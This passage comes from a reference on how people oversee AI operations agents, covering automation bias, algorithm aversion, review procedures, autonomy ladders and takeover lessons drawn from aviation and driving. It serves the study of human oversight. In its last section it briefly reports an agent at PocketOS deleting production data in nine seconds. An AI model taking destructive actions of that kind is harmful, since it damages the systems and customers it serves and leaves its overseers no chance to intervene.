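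The prevalence effect should apply to approvals in the same direction, though probably not to the same degree, because both tasks involve a long series of "nothing wrong here" decisions with an occasional exception. An engineer can run a query, whereas a searcher can only keep looking at the picture. Harmful proposals are also less rare in some kinds of work. In SREGym, agents' fixes failed in more than a fifth of runs, while a restart of one checkout server might do harm once in thousands of requests. An opposite tendency, called prevalence-induced concept change, leads people to widen their idea of what counts as a target as clear examples become rarer, so a bored reviewer might start objecting to harmless proposals.

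If the effect does carry over, a better automatic check makes reviewers more likely to miss the harmful proposals that get past it. The check removes most harmful proposals before anyone sees them, so reviewers encounter them less often.

### Time pressure and shared responsibility

Under time pressure, wrong AI advice overturned the pathologists' correct answers about as often as it did without a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the pathologists gave more weight to the AI. Relying on the AI also offset some of the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone. Rosbach and colleagues report that in other research, time pressure increased reliance on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others.

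People may also check less because they think somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment Skitka describes, members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. This can also happen when the other checker is a machine. In the flight simulation, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). An approval screen that lists "policy check passed", "second agent agrees" and "on-call approval required" could lead each party to assume that another has examined the database.

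### The shortcuts developers take

Software developers already review agents' work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom used agents daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They relied on reviewing its output afterwards, and used four shortcuts to do so.

| Shortcut | What developers described | How it fails on the checkout rollback |
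|---|---|---|
| Judge the plan in place of the work | One reads the plan and ignores what happens in between | The plan is sensible and leaves out the database |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Test results are quicker to review than code | Version 5.1 passed every test, on the old schema |
| Skim for anything odd | One glances over the function definitions before releasing code | Nothing in the proposal looks odd |
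| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier | An engineer new to the orders database accepts the agent's account |

The developer in the last row had read every line of the code and said "they looked legit". Reading code catches few problems if the reader can't tell good code from bad. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can agree even when both have overlooked the same record.

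Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some could work well if the material they rely on were better. One developer argued that people could stop reading agents' code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. That is a high standard, which the checkout tests would not have met.

The interviews also suggest that repeated review is one cause of fatigue. Each time an agent fixes a mistake, developers feel they have to review everything again, because the fix may have changed something else. A team could remove this cause by having its operations agent show exactly what differs from the previous version when it revises a rejected proposal.

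Interviews can't establish how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would later make decisions that depended on an understanding of how it worked.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

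A direct way to limit anchoring is to have reviewers commit to a view first. This is a type of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The main experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), compared three forcing designs with ordinary AI explanations among 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

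Bad advice can still sway reviewers who commit to an answer first. The pathologists had all judged the images alone beforehand, yet wrong advice overturned some of their correct answers. A full independent diagnosis would also take an operations team perhaps twenty minutes, and during an outage most engineers would type anything to get past that step. A shorter question, such as "What is the worst thing this change could break?", takes half a minute and directs attention to the proposed fix. Nobody has measured whether the shorter question works as well.

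### A test that could disprove the diagnosis

Telling people to verify an aid's instructions does little to stop them from following wrong ones. In a second flight simulation, with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could check the instructions and others that they must. Of six wrong instructions, those told they could check followed 3.84 on average and those told they must followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect.

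*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that every important decision should state the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can check. An agent that writes "Roll back, because the release caused the slowdown" does not state when the rollback would be unsafe. It could instead write "Roll back, unless version 5.1 fails to save a test order on the current schema." An agent could invent a condition that sounds good, but the reviewer would still have something to test.

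Lumbroso's paper proposes the test but does not measure its effect. The case for the test rests on more general evidence that people catch errors when an answer is easy to verify, and on the result not depending on the reviewer's alertness. The approval system can enforce the test by keeping the approve button inactive until a result is recorded. This takes about a minute in the checkout case, and it is more reliable under pressure than asking reviewers to think carefully, provided the test is quick and someone prepared it before the incident. A team needs an emergency override for when the test system is down, and should count how often people use it.

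In the checkout case, a query that checks only whether the agent's diagnosis is wrong would pass, so the team also needs to test the fix.

### A second reviewer

In half of the flights in Skitka's second experiment, a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring. These pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, much as a second engineer would have other work. Studies of visual search found a similar result. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly.

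In both cases the two people worked side by side rather than judging separately. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of harmful proposals, together they will catch 84%. But suppose 30% of harmful proposals have a flaw that no one could see from the bundle. A reviewer who catches 60% overall must then be catching about 86% of the visible flaws, and adding a second reviewer raises the total to only 69%. The second reviewer adds much more if they look at different evidence, such as the database instead of the agent's summary.

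A second review at least doubles the staff time spent on review, and at night it may mean waking someone while customers wait. Engineers would probably accept a second review before deleting a volume but resent one before restarting a server. During an incident, a team could reserve second reviews for irreversible actions and show the second reviewer the proposed change without the first reviewer's opinion.

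### An argued counter-case

A second AI model could write the strongest argument against each proposal. No study described here measured whether this reduces how often reviewers approve harmful proposals. The closest evidence comes from a study by Xu and colleagues, in which seeing explanations for two rival answers clearly helped people only on questions the model had already answered correctly.

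There is also reason to expect counter-cases to do harm. Lumbroso cites an experiment in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A fluent objection might similarly lead reviewers to reject sound proposals. If 95 of 100 proposals are sound, 95 counter-cases will support the wrong decision, and reviewers will learn to skip them. Each one also takes perhaps a minute to read, which is a lot during an outage.

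A counter-case seems most useful for a rare, irreversible action, and only if it ends with something the reviewer can test. For example, "The old version may not be compatible" only adds worry, but "Version 5.1 never fills delivery_slot, so run this query" gives the reviewer a check that could save the orders.

### Fewer requests, and training about the errors

Reducing the number of routine requests addresses both habit and rarity. Suppose the agent sends 200 requests a week, four of them harmful, and the team lets it carry out the 160 that seem safest without review. One of those 160 is harmful. The reviewer now sees 40 requests, three of them harmful, so the harmful share rises from 2% to 7.5%. If this raises the reviewer's catch rate from 30% to 60%, they stop an average of 1.8 harmful actions a week instead of 1.2. If the catch rate rises only to 35%, they stop 1.05, slightly fewer than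 before the change.

These catch rates are invented, because no one has measured the effect on operations reviewers. In visual search, even 10% counts as low prevalence, so a smaller queue probably won't remove the problem. But shrinking the queue is the only remedy here that saves time, and it leaves reviewers with more attention during an incident. Teams can also raise prevalence by adding test cases to the queue.

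Skitka found one other remedy that worked. Before flying, some students in the second experiment learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The added training had no effect on omission errors. The result conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, although a reduction of a third is also well short of prevention. The explanation takes a few minutes and adds no work during an incident, but the experiment lasted a single session, and the benefit could fade over months of routine approvals.

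### A review procedure for the checkout rollback

The following procedure combines the easier remedies. It is a reasonable inference from the evidence above, but no one has tested it as a whole. The times are estimates for the invented online shop.

1. **State the worst outcome (30 seconds).** At 14:13 the engineer sees the symptoms and the exact change, replacing checkout 5.2 with 5.1 on 20 servers. The screen hides the agent's diagnosis and confidence. The engineer writes: "Orders could stop."
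2. **Find the claim that prevents it (20 seconds).** The team's list for rollbacks, which someone wrote before the incident, requires that the old version can write to the current schema.
3. **Run the test that could disprove that claim (one minute).** The system saves a test order with 5.1 on a copy of the current database. The order fails because "delivery_slot" has no value. The approve button stays inactive.
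4. **Read the diagnosis and compare the options (one minute).** The release did cause the slowdown, so the engineer keeps that part of the agent's work. Waiting ten minutes for a safer fix costs less than losing orders.
5. **Decide, and record what would change the decision (20 seconds).** One named engineer writes: "Rejected. Will reconsider if the column becomes optional and the test order succeeds." The agent can now prepare the safer proposal, and its next bundle should show only what has changed.

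The review takes just over three minutes. If checkout had failed completely, the engineer could skip the first and fourth steps but should still run the test, because a rollback that can't save orders would not end the outage. If the test can't run, the engineer can ask the database's owner to check the column list independently.

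## Why reviewers reject or ignore sound proposals, and what reduces it

A month after the rollback that would have stopped all orders, another release slows the online shop's checkout. This release does not touch the database, and the agent's proposed rollback passes every check. But the on-call engineer remembers the earlier rollback, rejects this one and spends half an hour looking for the slow code.

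### What under-trust costs

Customers wait half an hour longer than necessary, which is part of the cost D of withholding a sound action. The engineer also repeats an investigation the agent has already finished. *A tale of two incident responses*, by the monitoring software vendor Grafana Labs, describes an incident at the company in which its AI assistant found the cause in 8 minutes and the on-call engineer found it in 28. This is a single incident that the vendor chose to publish, so it is weak evidence of typical time savings.

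When incidents queue, a delay in handling one also delays those behind it. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models this effect for doctors, whose patients wait longer when changes in reliance on AI slow the service. Suppose an engineer receives an average of four alerts an hour and spends an average of ten minutes on each. If arrivals and handling times vary randomly, the average time from alert to resolution is 30 minutes under a standard queueing formula. Two extra minutes of rechecking per alert would double it to an hour.

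People may also stop using a tool altogether. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which some customer service agents with access to an AI tool did not use it. An operations team that switches its agent off loses the sound proposals along with the harmful ones.

Under-trust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

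### Acting on alerts and relaxing during silence

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. "Compliance" means acting when the system gives an alert, as when an engineer gets out of bed because the agent has reported a fault. "Reliance", in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this reference, means relaxing when the system gives no alert, as when the engineer sleeps because the agent has reported nothing.

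In theory, false alarms should make engineers less likely to act on alerts (compliance), and missed alarms should make them less likely to assume all is well when there is no alert (reliance). Suppose an agent checks a service 1,000 times and a fault is present in 10 of those checks. It reports 9 of the faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 990 checks without a fault. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alerts are real, but when it raises no alert, there is no fault 99.9% of the time. An engineer could sensibly verify each alert before acting and ignore the dashboards the rest of the time.

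People don't neatly separate compliance from reliance. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and two other groups had aids that were right in 48 of 80 trials. The 32 errors were all false alarms for one of these aids and all misses for the other.

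Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm when their aid also gave false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds when the aid was perfect. Students whose aid gave false alarms still acted on 93% of true alarms, so the main loss was time spent double-checking. Students whose aid missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds, because they knew its alarms were always real.

Both faulty aids led students to watch the gauge during silence, which made their tracking worse. Students whose aid gave false alarms didn't need to do this, because that aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Students with the false-alarm aid even detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. An operations agent that keeps waking engineers for harmless blips may therefore also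 lead them to keep checking the system when the agent is quiet. But each group had only about eight students, and few teams would keep an agent that was wrong 40% of the time, as these aids were.

Reducing false alarms without regard to missed problems would also be a mistake. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. A team has to weigh the effort of checking a false alarm against the harm from an unreported outage.

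### Less "cry wolf" than expected

Air traffic control has very high rates of false alarms. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of alerts about possible collisions between aircraft at cruising altitudes were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings about flying too low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reported that experts classified 313 of 315 collision alerts in one West African airspace as false.

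*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones, using radar records of 497 alerts at five American facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often.

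Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert against what they knew, which may explain the result. An engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. lacks that knowledge of the system's current state and may find it harder to tell a true alert from a false one. The study compared facilities and did not assign false alert rates at random, so other differences between facilities could have hidden an effect. Still, its evidence comes from professionals at work, and it suggests that a team can limit the harm from false alarms by making alerts quick to check.

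### Losing confidence after seeing an error

When an alert proves false, the engineer sees the agent fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies on how people react when they see an algorithm fail. Participants forecast the success of business students or ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

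The model forecast better than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The 741 people who saw the model and a person forecast side by side were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its small errors, but did not consistently lose confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors.

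In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which seems to be the opposite result. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's, and 66% preferred it to their own.

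The two sets of results are consistent because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. People therefore seem to start with reasonable trust in an algorithm and lose it quickly once they see errors. They are also more willing to let an algorithm replace another person's judgement than their own.

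Expertise can make under-trust worse. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts as a result. An on-call engineer is an expert, has probably seen the agent fail and compares its proposals with their own judgement. All of this suggests that engineers will tend to reject too many sound proposals, although none of these experiments involved an outage.

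### Reactions to errors by newer AI

Generative AI output is more complicated than a forecast, so people may react differently to its mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it succeeded. The last column below is $0.50 multiplied by the success rate they had seen.

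| Errors in ten tasks | Average bid | Expected winnings from one try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less for tools that made more errors, but only 6 cents less when expected winnings fell by 20 cents. The gap between bids and expected winnings was largest for the most reliable tool. The low bids don't prove under-trust, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could, or may have disliked the risk. But the small difference between groups suggests that people adjusted too little to the tool's reliability, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

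Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. A team therefore has little reason to assume that an occasional mistake on an easy task will ruin an agent's reputation.

### Explaining errors and allowing changes

After a mistake, a team can explain why it happened. Anthis and colleagues propose that people's use of a tool depends partly on how clearly they understand what it can and can't do. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what calculators are for. Anthis and colleagues' experiment did not test explanations, but the idea suggests that a useful one would clarify the tool's abilities and limits.

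Telling the shop's engineers that "the agent proposed the rollback without opening the schema record" limits their distrust to releases that change the database, whereas "the model made a mistake" gives them a reason to distrust everything. The team should base the explanation on the logs, not on the agent's own account. It should also fix the fault before explaining it, because a convincing explanation could restore trust that the agent hasn't earned.

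Letting reviewers change a proposal has better experimental support. In three forecasting studies where participants could earn money for accuracy, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, an engineer who dislikes a rollback of all 20 servers might accept it after reducing the first step to one server.

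However, changing a command can break things, unlike changing a forecast by a few points. The display could offer safe adjustments, such as a smaller canary, a later start or a stricter stopping rule. Any larger edit creates a new proposal, so the system should run all the checks again.

### A record for each class of incident

An overall success rate can cause both over-trust and under-trust. In the online shop's record, 66 of 100 proposals were right. Suppose they divide like this:

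| Class of proposal | Proposals | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 45 | 43 |
| Roll back a release | 35 | 20 |
| Change the database | 20 | 3 |

An engineer who treats every proposal as 66% likely to be right will reject too many restarts and approve too many database changes. Showing engineers the record for each class of proposal would reduce both errors, if they use it. The 2015 studies give some reason to doubt that they will, because people saw the model outperform a person and still avoided it. But those people saw the model's errors one at a time, and a summary might work better. *In Praise of Computation* found that information about an algorithm persuades a significant number of people to choose it but leaves many others unpersuaded.

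A record can also show that reviewers are right to distrust an agent, in which case persuading them to trust it would be a mistake. Elastic, which sells search and security software, reports that analysts could not trust its security agents when about 40% of their verdicts were wrong. The company kept the same models but raised the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 92% by giving the agents more context, including the reasons analysts had recorded for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days.

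### Widening authority step by step

A team can build such a record before the agent is allowed to change anything. Agent Control Plane's *Agent graduation ladder* describes five levels for operations agents. At the first level, the system grades the agent's requests but never carries them out. A person approves each request at the next two levels, while at the top two, software approves any request that passes the safety policy. An administrator decides when an agent moves from human to automatic approval.

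AWS describes a similar design in which software calculates a trust score and converts sustained scores into four levels of autonomy. Human overrides count towards the score, which could reinforce reviewers' errors, because rejecting sound proposals would lower the agent's score and approving proposals carelessly would raise it. A team should score the agent on the outcomes of its actions where it can. It should also raise the agent's autonomy separately for each class of action, because a good record of restarting servers is little evidence that the agent's database changes will be sound.

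Gradual promotion is slow for rare incidents. If the shop needs one database change a week, it will take more than a year to collect the 59 flawless proposals needed to show an error rate below 5%, and the model will probably change in that time. Some classes of action may therefore never qualify.

### Amazon's Kiro triage agent

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an account from Amazon, shows how a team might combine these remedies. It describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. The agent runs on Kiro's command-line tool, which Amazon sells, so the company has a reason to present the agent favorably.

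In the main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, narrowing the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommending a next step. The on-call engineer decided what to do. Each claim linked to the query that produced it, so the engineer could check the work without repeating it.

The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. This lets the team collect thousands of completed runs at little risk.

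Engineers' corrections carry over to every later session. Dietvorst and colleagues list the belief that algorithms can't learn among earlier researchers' explanations for algorithm aversion, and storing corrections addresses that belief directly. An engineer who corrects the agent once and never sees the same mistake again has good reason to keep using it. But a wrong correction would also reach every later session, and Somarouthu acknowledges that the system for capturing lessons has failed at times. Engineers review the new playbooks the agent drafts.

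The speed of one investigation and the number of completed runs don't show how often the diagnoses were right or how often engineers rejected correct ones. The case is good evidence that a team can work this way, but weak evidence that the team's trust in the agent matches the agent's reliability.

### Why a general campaign trades one error for the other

Reviewers do not get better at distinguishing sound proposals from harmful ones when a manager tells them to be more careful after a bad approval, or to trust the agent more after a long outage.

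This invented example has 80 sound proposals and 20 harmful ones. In the first three rows, the reviewer is equally able to tell them apart, and the only difference is how suspicious a proposal must look before the reviewer rejects it. In the last row, a better check improves the reviewer's ability to tell them apart. A false rejection costs $5,000 in every row.

| Reviewer | Sound proposals rejected | Harmful proposals approved | Total cost if a miss costs $95,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $5,000 |
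|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 8 | $840,000 | $120,000 |
| After "trust the agent more" | 8 | 11 | $1,085,000 | $95,000 |
| After "be more careful" | 32 | 4 | $540,000 | $180,000 |
| With a better check | 8 | 4 | $420,000 | $60,000 |

More caution saves money when missing a bad proposal is expensive, but wastes it when the mistake is cheap. A team could reasonably ask reviewers to be more cautious with database changes and less cautious with restarts, but the same instruction for all proposals will be wrong for some of them. The better check costs least in both cases, not counting the time it takes.

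Some evidence suggests that automation bias can fall without algorithm aversion rising. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment showed less automation bias than the public, but the two groups had nearly the same rate of algorithm aversion (44.4% and 45.1%). In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, precise descriptions of the AI's moves produced a similar result.

At the online shop, a warning to "be careful with rollbacks" would have stopped the first rollback and encouraged the engineer to reject the second. The test order fails for the first and passes for the second, which gives the engineer a reason to approve the second.

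## Taking control back from an automated system

Sometimes approving or rejecting a proposal is no longer enough. The agent may already have changed the system several times without fixing it, or it may stop and page an engineer because nothing has worked. The engineer then has to take control of a system that the agent has been running. Almost all research on why takeovers fail comes from control rooms, aircraft and cars.

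### Rare, hard cases and lost practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants, but its argument applies widely. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, including stepping in when the automation fails. By then, something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but the automation has taken away the routine work that kept the operator skilled.

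Suppose six on-call engineers share 100 incidents a month, 95 routine and five hard. An agent then resolves 90 of the routine ones and one of the hard ones, leaving the engineers with nine incidents, four of them hard. Each engineer now handles one or two incidents a month instead of about 17, but the share of hard ones has risen from 5% to 44%.

Operators also lose track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, so they could work out what the plant would probably do next and what they might have to do about it. Someone who has to act immediately can't do this, and decides on very little information.

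Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If an agent restarts a server whenever its memory fills up, customers may notice nothing for weeks while the leak gets worse. By the time restarts stop helping, the engineer has a much larger problem. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Asking people to watch the automation doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

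Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and some of it concerns physical skills that an engineer typing commands doesn't need. Its points about knowledge apply more directly. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later operators would not have. Engineers who spent years on call before agents arrived have a similar advantage over new colleagues.

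### What happens when automation does more

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, and examined how people coped after it failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with lower situation awareness. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely occurred because people had switched from actively working through the problem to passively following along.

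Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did more of a task or continued to a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The researchers measured correlations with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| As the degree of automation rises | Average correlation |
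|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The effect was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation between that change and performance after a failure was −0.90, though this figure appears to come from only two experiments, judging by the results for individual studies. If the effect holds for operations agents, an engineer who receives a diagnosis and chooses the fix should be better prepared to take over than one who only approves the agent's choice.

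Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple laboratory tasks. They looked separately at the four that tested other participants, and added an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. They found little support for the trade-off in complex work. In the simulator experiment, more automation improved situation awareness but made no difference to routine performance.

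Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full simulator and concluded that the trade-offs were absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that the study had not properly tested the effect.

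Operations teams most need evidence on how experts perform after automation fails, and the studies behind this disagreement provide little. Only one of the five experiments in Jamieson and Skraaning's first comparison has a result for how well people did the main task after the failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. The evidence for the lumberjack effect therefore comes mainly from novices, with too little from experts to confirm or refute it. Nuclear operators are also in the control room while the automation runs, but an on-call engineer may be asleep at that time.

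Better displays might help. According to NASA slides, transparency that supports situation awareness can reduce the problems after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of display quality, but they had too few studies to rule one out.

### Takeover times in cars

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Each study measured how long drivers took to resume control after a warning or an event on the road. Average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

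Much of this range reflects how urgently drivers had to act. In one study, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign in an average of 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. Within single studies, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. This improvement suggests that some of the delay comes from not knowing what a takeover involves.

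These times end when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A driver can do any of these before understanding the situation, because they take much less thought than working out where the other cars are and what they will do. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with more time took over later but more skilfully. It described less than seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another review suggested ten. Both figures are well above the 2.72-second average for a first action.

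In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that the meta-analysis measured how long takeovers took, not their quality. They add that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages, and that the collisions come from these outliers. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings on how attentive drivers are before a takeover, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

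An operations team can make the same mistake if it measures how quickly engineers acknowledge a page. An engineer can tap "acknowledge" within 30 seconds and still need 20 minutes to understand the incident.

### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its two recorders. The account below follows the agency's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), with times in UTC.

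Before 02:10, the autopilot was flying the aircraft at about 35,000 feet. Around 02:00, the captain gave up his seat to a second copilot, listened to the two copilots' briefing and left the cockpit. The copilot in the right seat was the pilot flying. He had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague in the left seat had 6,547.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The right-seat copilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The speed shown on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the left-seat copilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out the system's messages in a disorganised way, then noticed the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The right-seat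 copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

The left speed display was correct again by 02:10:36, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. At 02:10:51 a stall warning began to sound continuously, and the pilot flying raised the nose. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots normally recover by lowering the nose.

Soon after 02:11, all three speed readings agreed. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. At 02:11:37 the left-seat copilot said "controls to the left" and took priority over the controls, but his colleague took priority back almost immediately without announcing it. The captain returned about five seconds later. The speed readings then became invalid again and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

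At 02:12, both copilots said they had no valid displays. At about 02:12:17 the pilot flying began to lower the nose, which was the right response. The speed readings returned, and the stall warning, which had stopped deep in the stall, started again just as he began to correct it.

At 02:13:32 the pilot flying said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. About 15 seconds later, both copilots were moving their controls at the same time, and the pilot flying said "go ahead you have the controls".

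Ground proximity warnings began at 02:14:17. The recordings stopped 11 seconds later, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The original fault was brief, but the crew's response turned it into a stall. The pilot flying took control at once, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall in time. BEA lists this among several causes, including inappropriate control inputs and a failure to connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for them.

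Lack of practice explains only part of this. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. BEA's 41 recommendations cover cockpit design and the captain's relief as well as training, so the accident is not simply proof of Bainbridge's argument.

### What carries over to an incident at night

The on-call engineer's position is closest to the captain's. The captain came back a minute and a half into the emergency, as the main alarm was about to stop, and had to work out what was wrong with the aircraft and what his colleagues had done to it. Similarly, when an engineer joins after an agent has made four changes, the symptoms on the screen may come from the original fault, one of the changes or both.

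Misleading silence and unclear control are also problems in AI operations. An alert may clear because the service has recovered, or because the monitoring has stopped receiving data. If an engineer and an agent both try to correct the same service, each can undo the other's work without either noticing.

However, the engineer usually has far more time than a pilot or driver. A team can often freeze all changes to its software while customers put up with a slow checkout, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The agent's actions are also logged, so the engineer can read exactly what it did, especially if it leaves a good written note. Takeover times from driving are therefore a poor guide, and the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators spent getting a feel for the plant are probably a better one.

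Some incidents are over in less than a minute. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production data in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to take over and stop it.

The engineer may also never have watched the agent work. The Air France copilots were in the cockpit and had discussed the weather ahead, whereas an engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. knows nothing about the incident. Keeping people actively involved in decisions, which the work by Endsley and Kiris would support, isn't possible while they are asleep, so the team has to give the engineer time to catch up instead.

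### Should agents respond first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should be the first to respond to every alert. Teams have traditionally set few alerts because each one might wake somebody. If an agent investigates them, a team can watch for much weaker signs of trouble, such as slow requests becoming 3% slower. The agent would close false alarms, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence ready. Tane is building such a product, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

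Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that has been the first responder for several months when the company's automated system for testing and releasing code fails. It typically posts a first analysis within 15 minutes. In one case, it found that some tests had disappeared because someone had switched on a feature flag that morning, and that switching it off would be safe. A person switched it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. This is the company's account of its own product.

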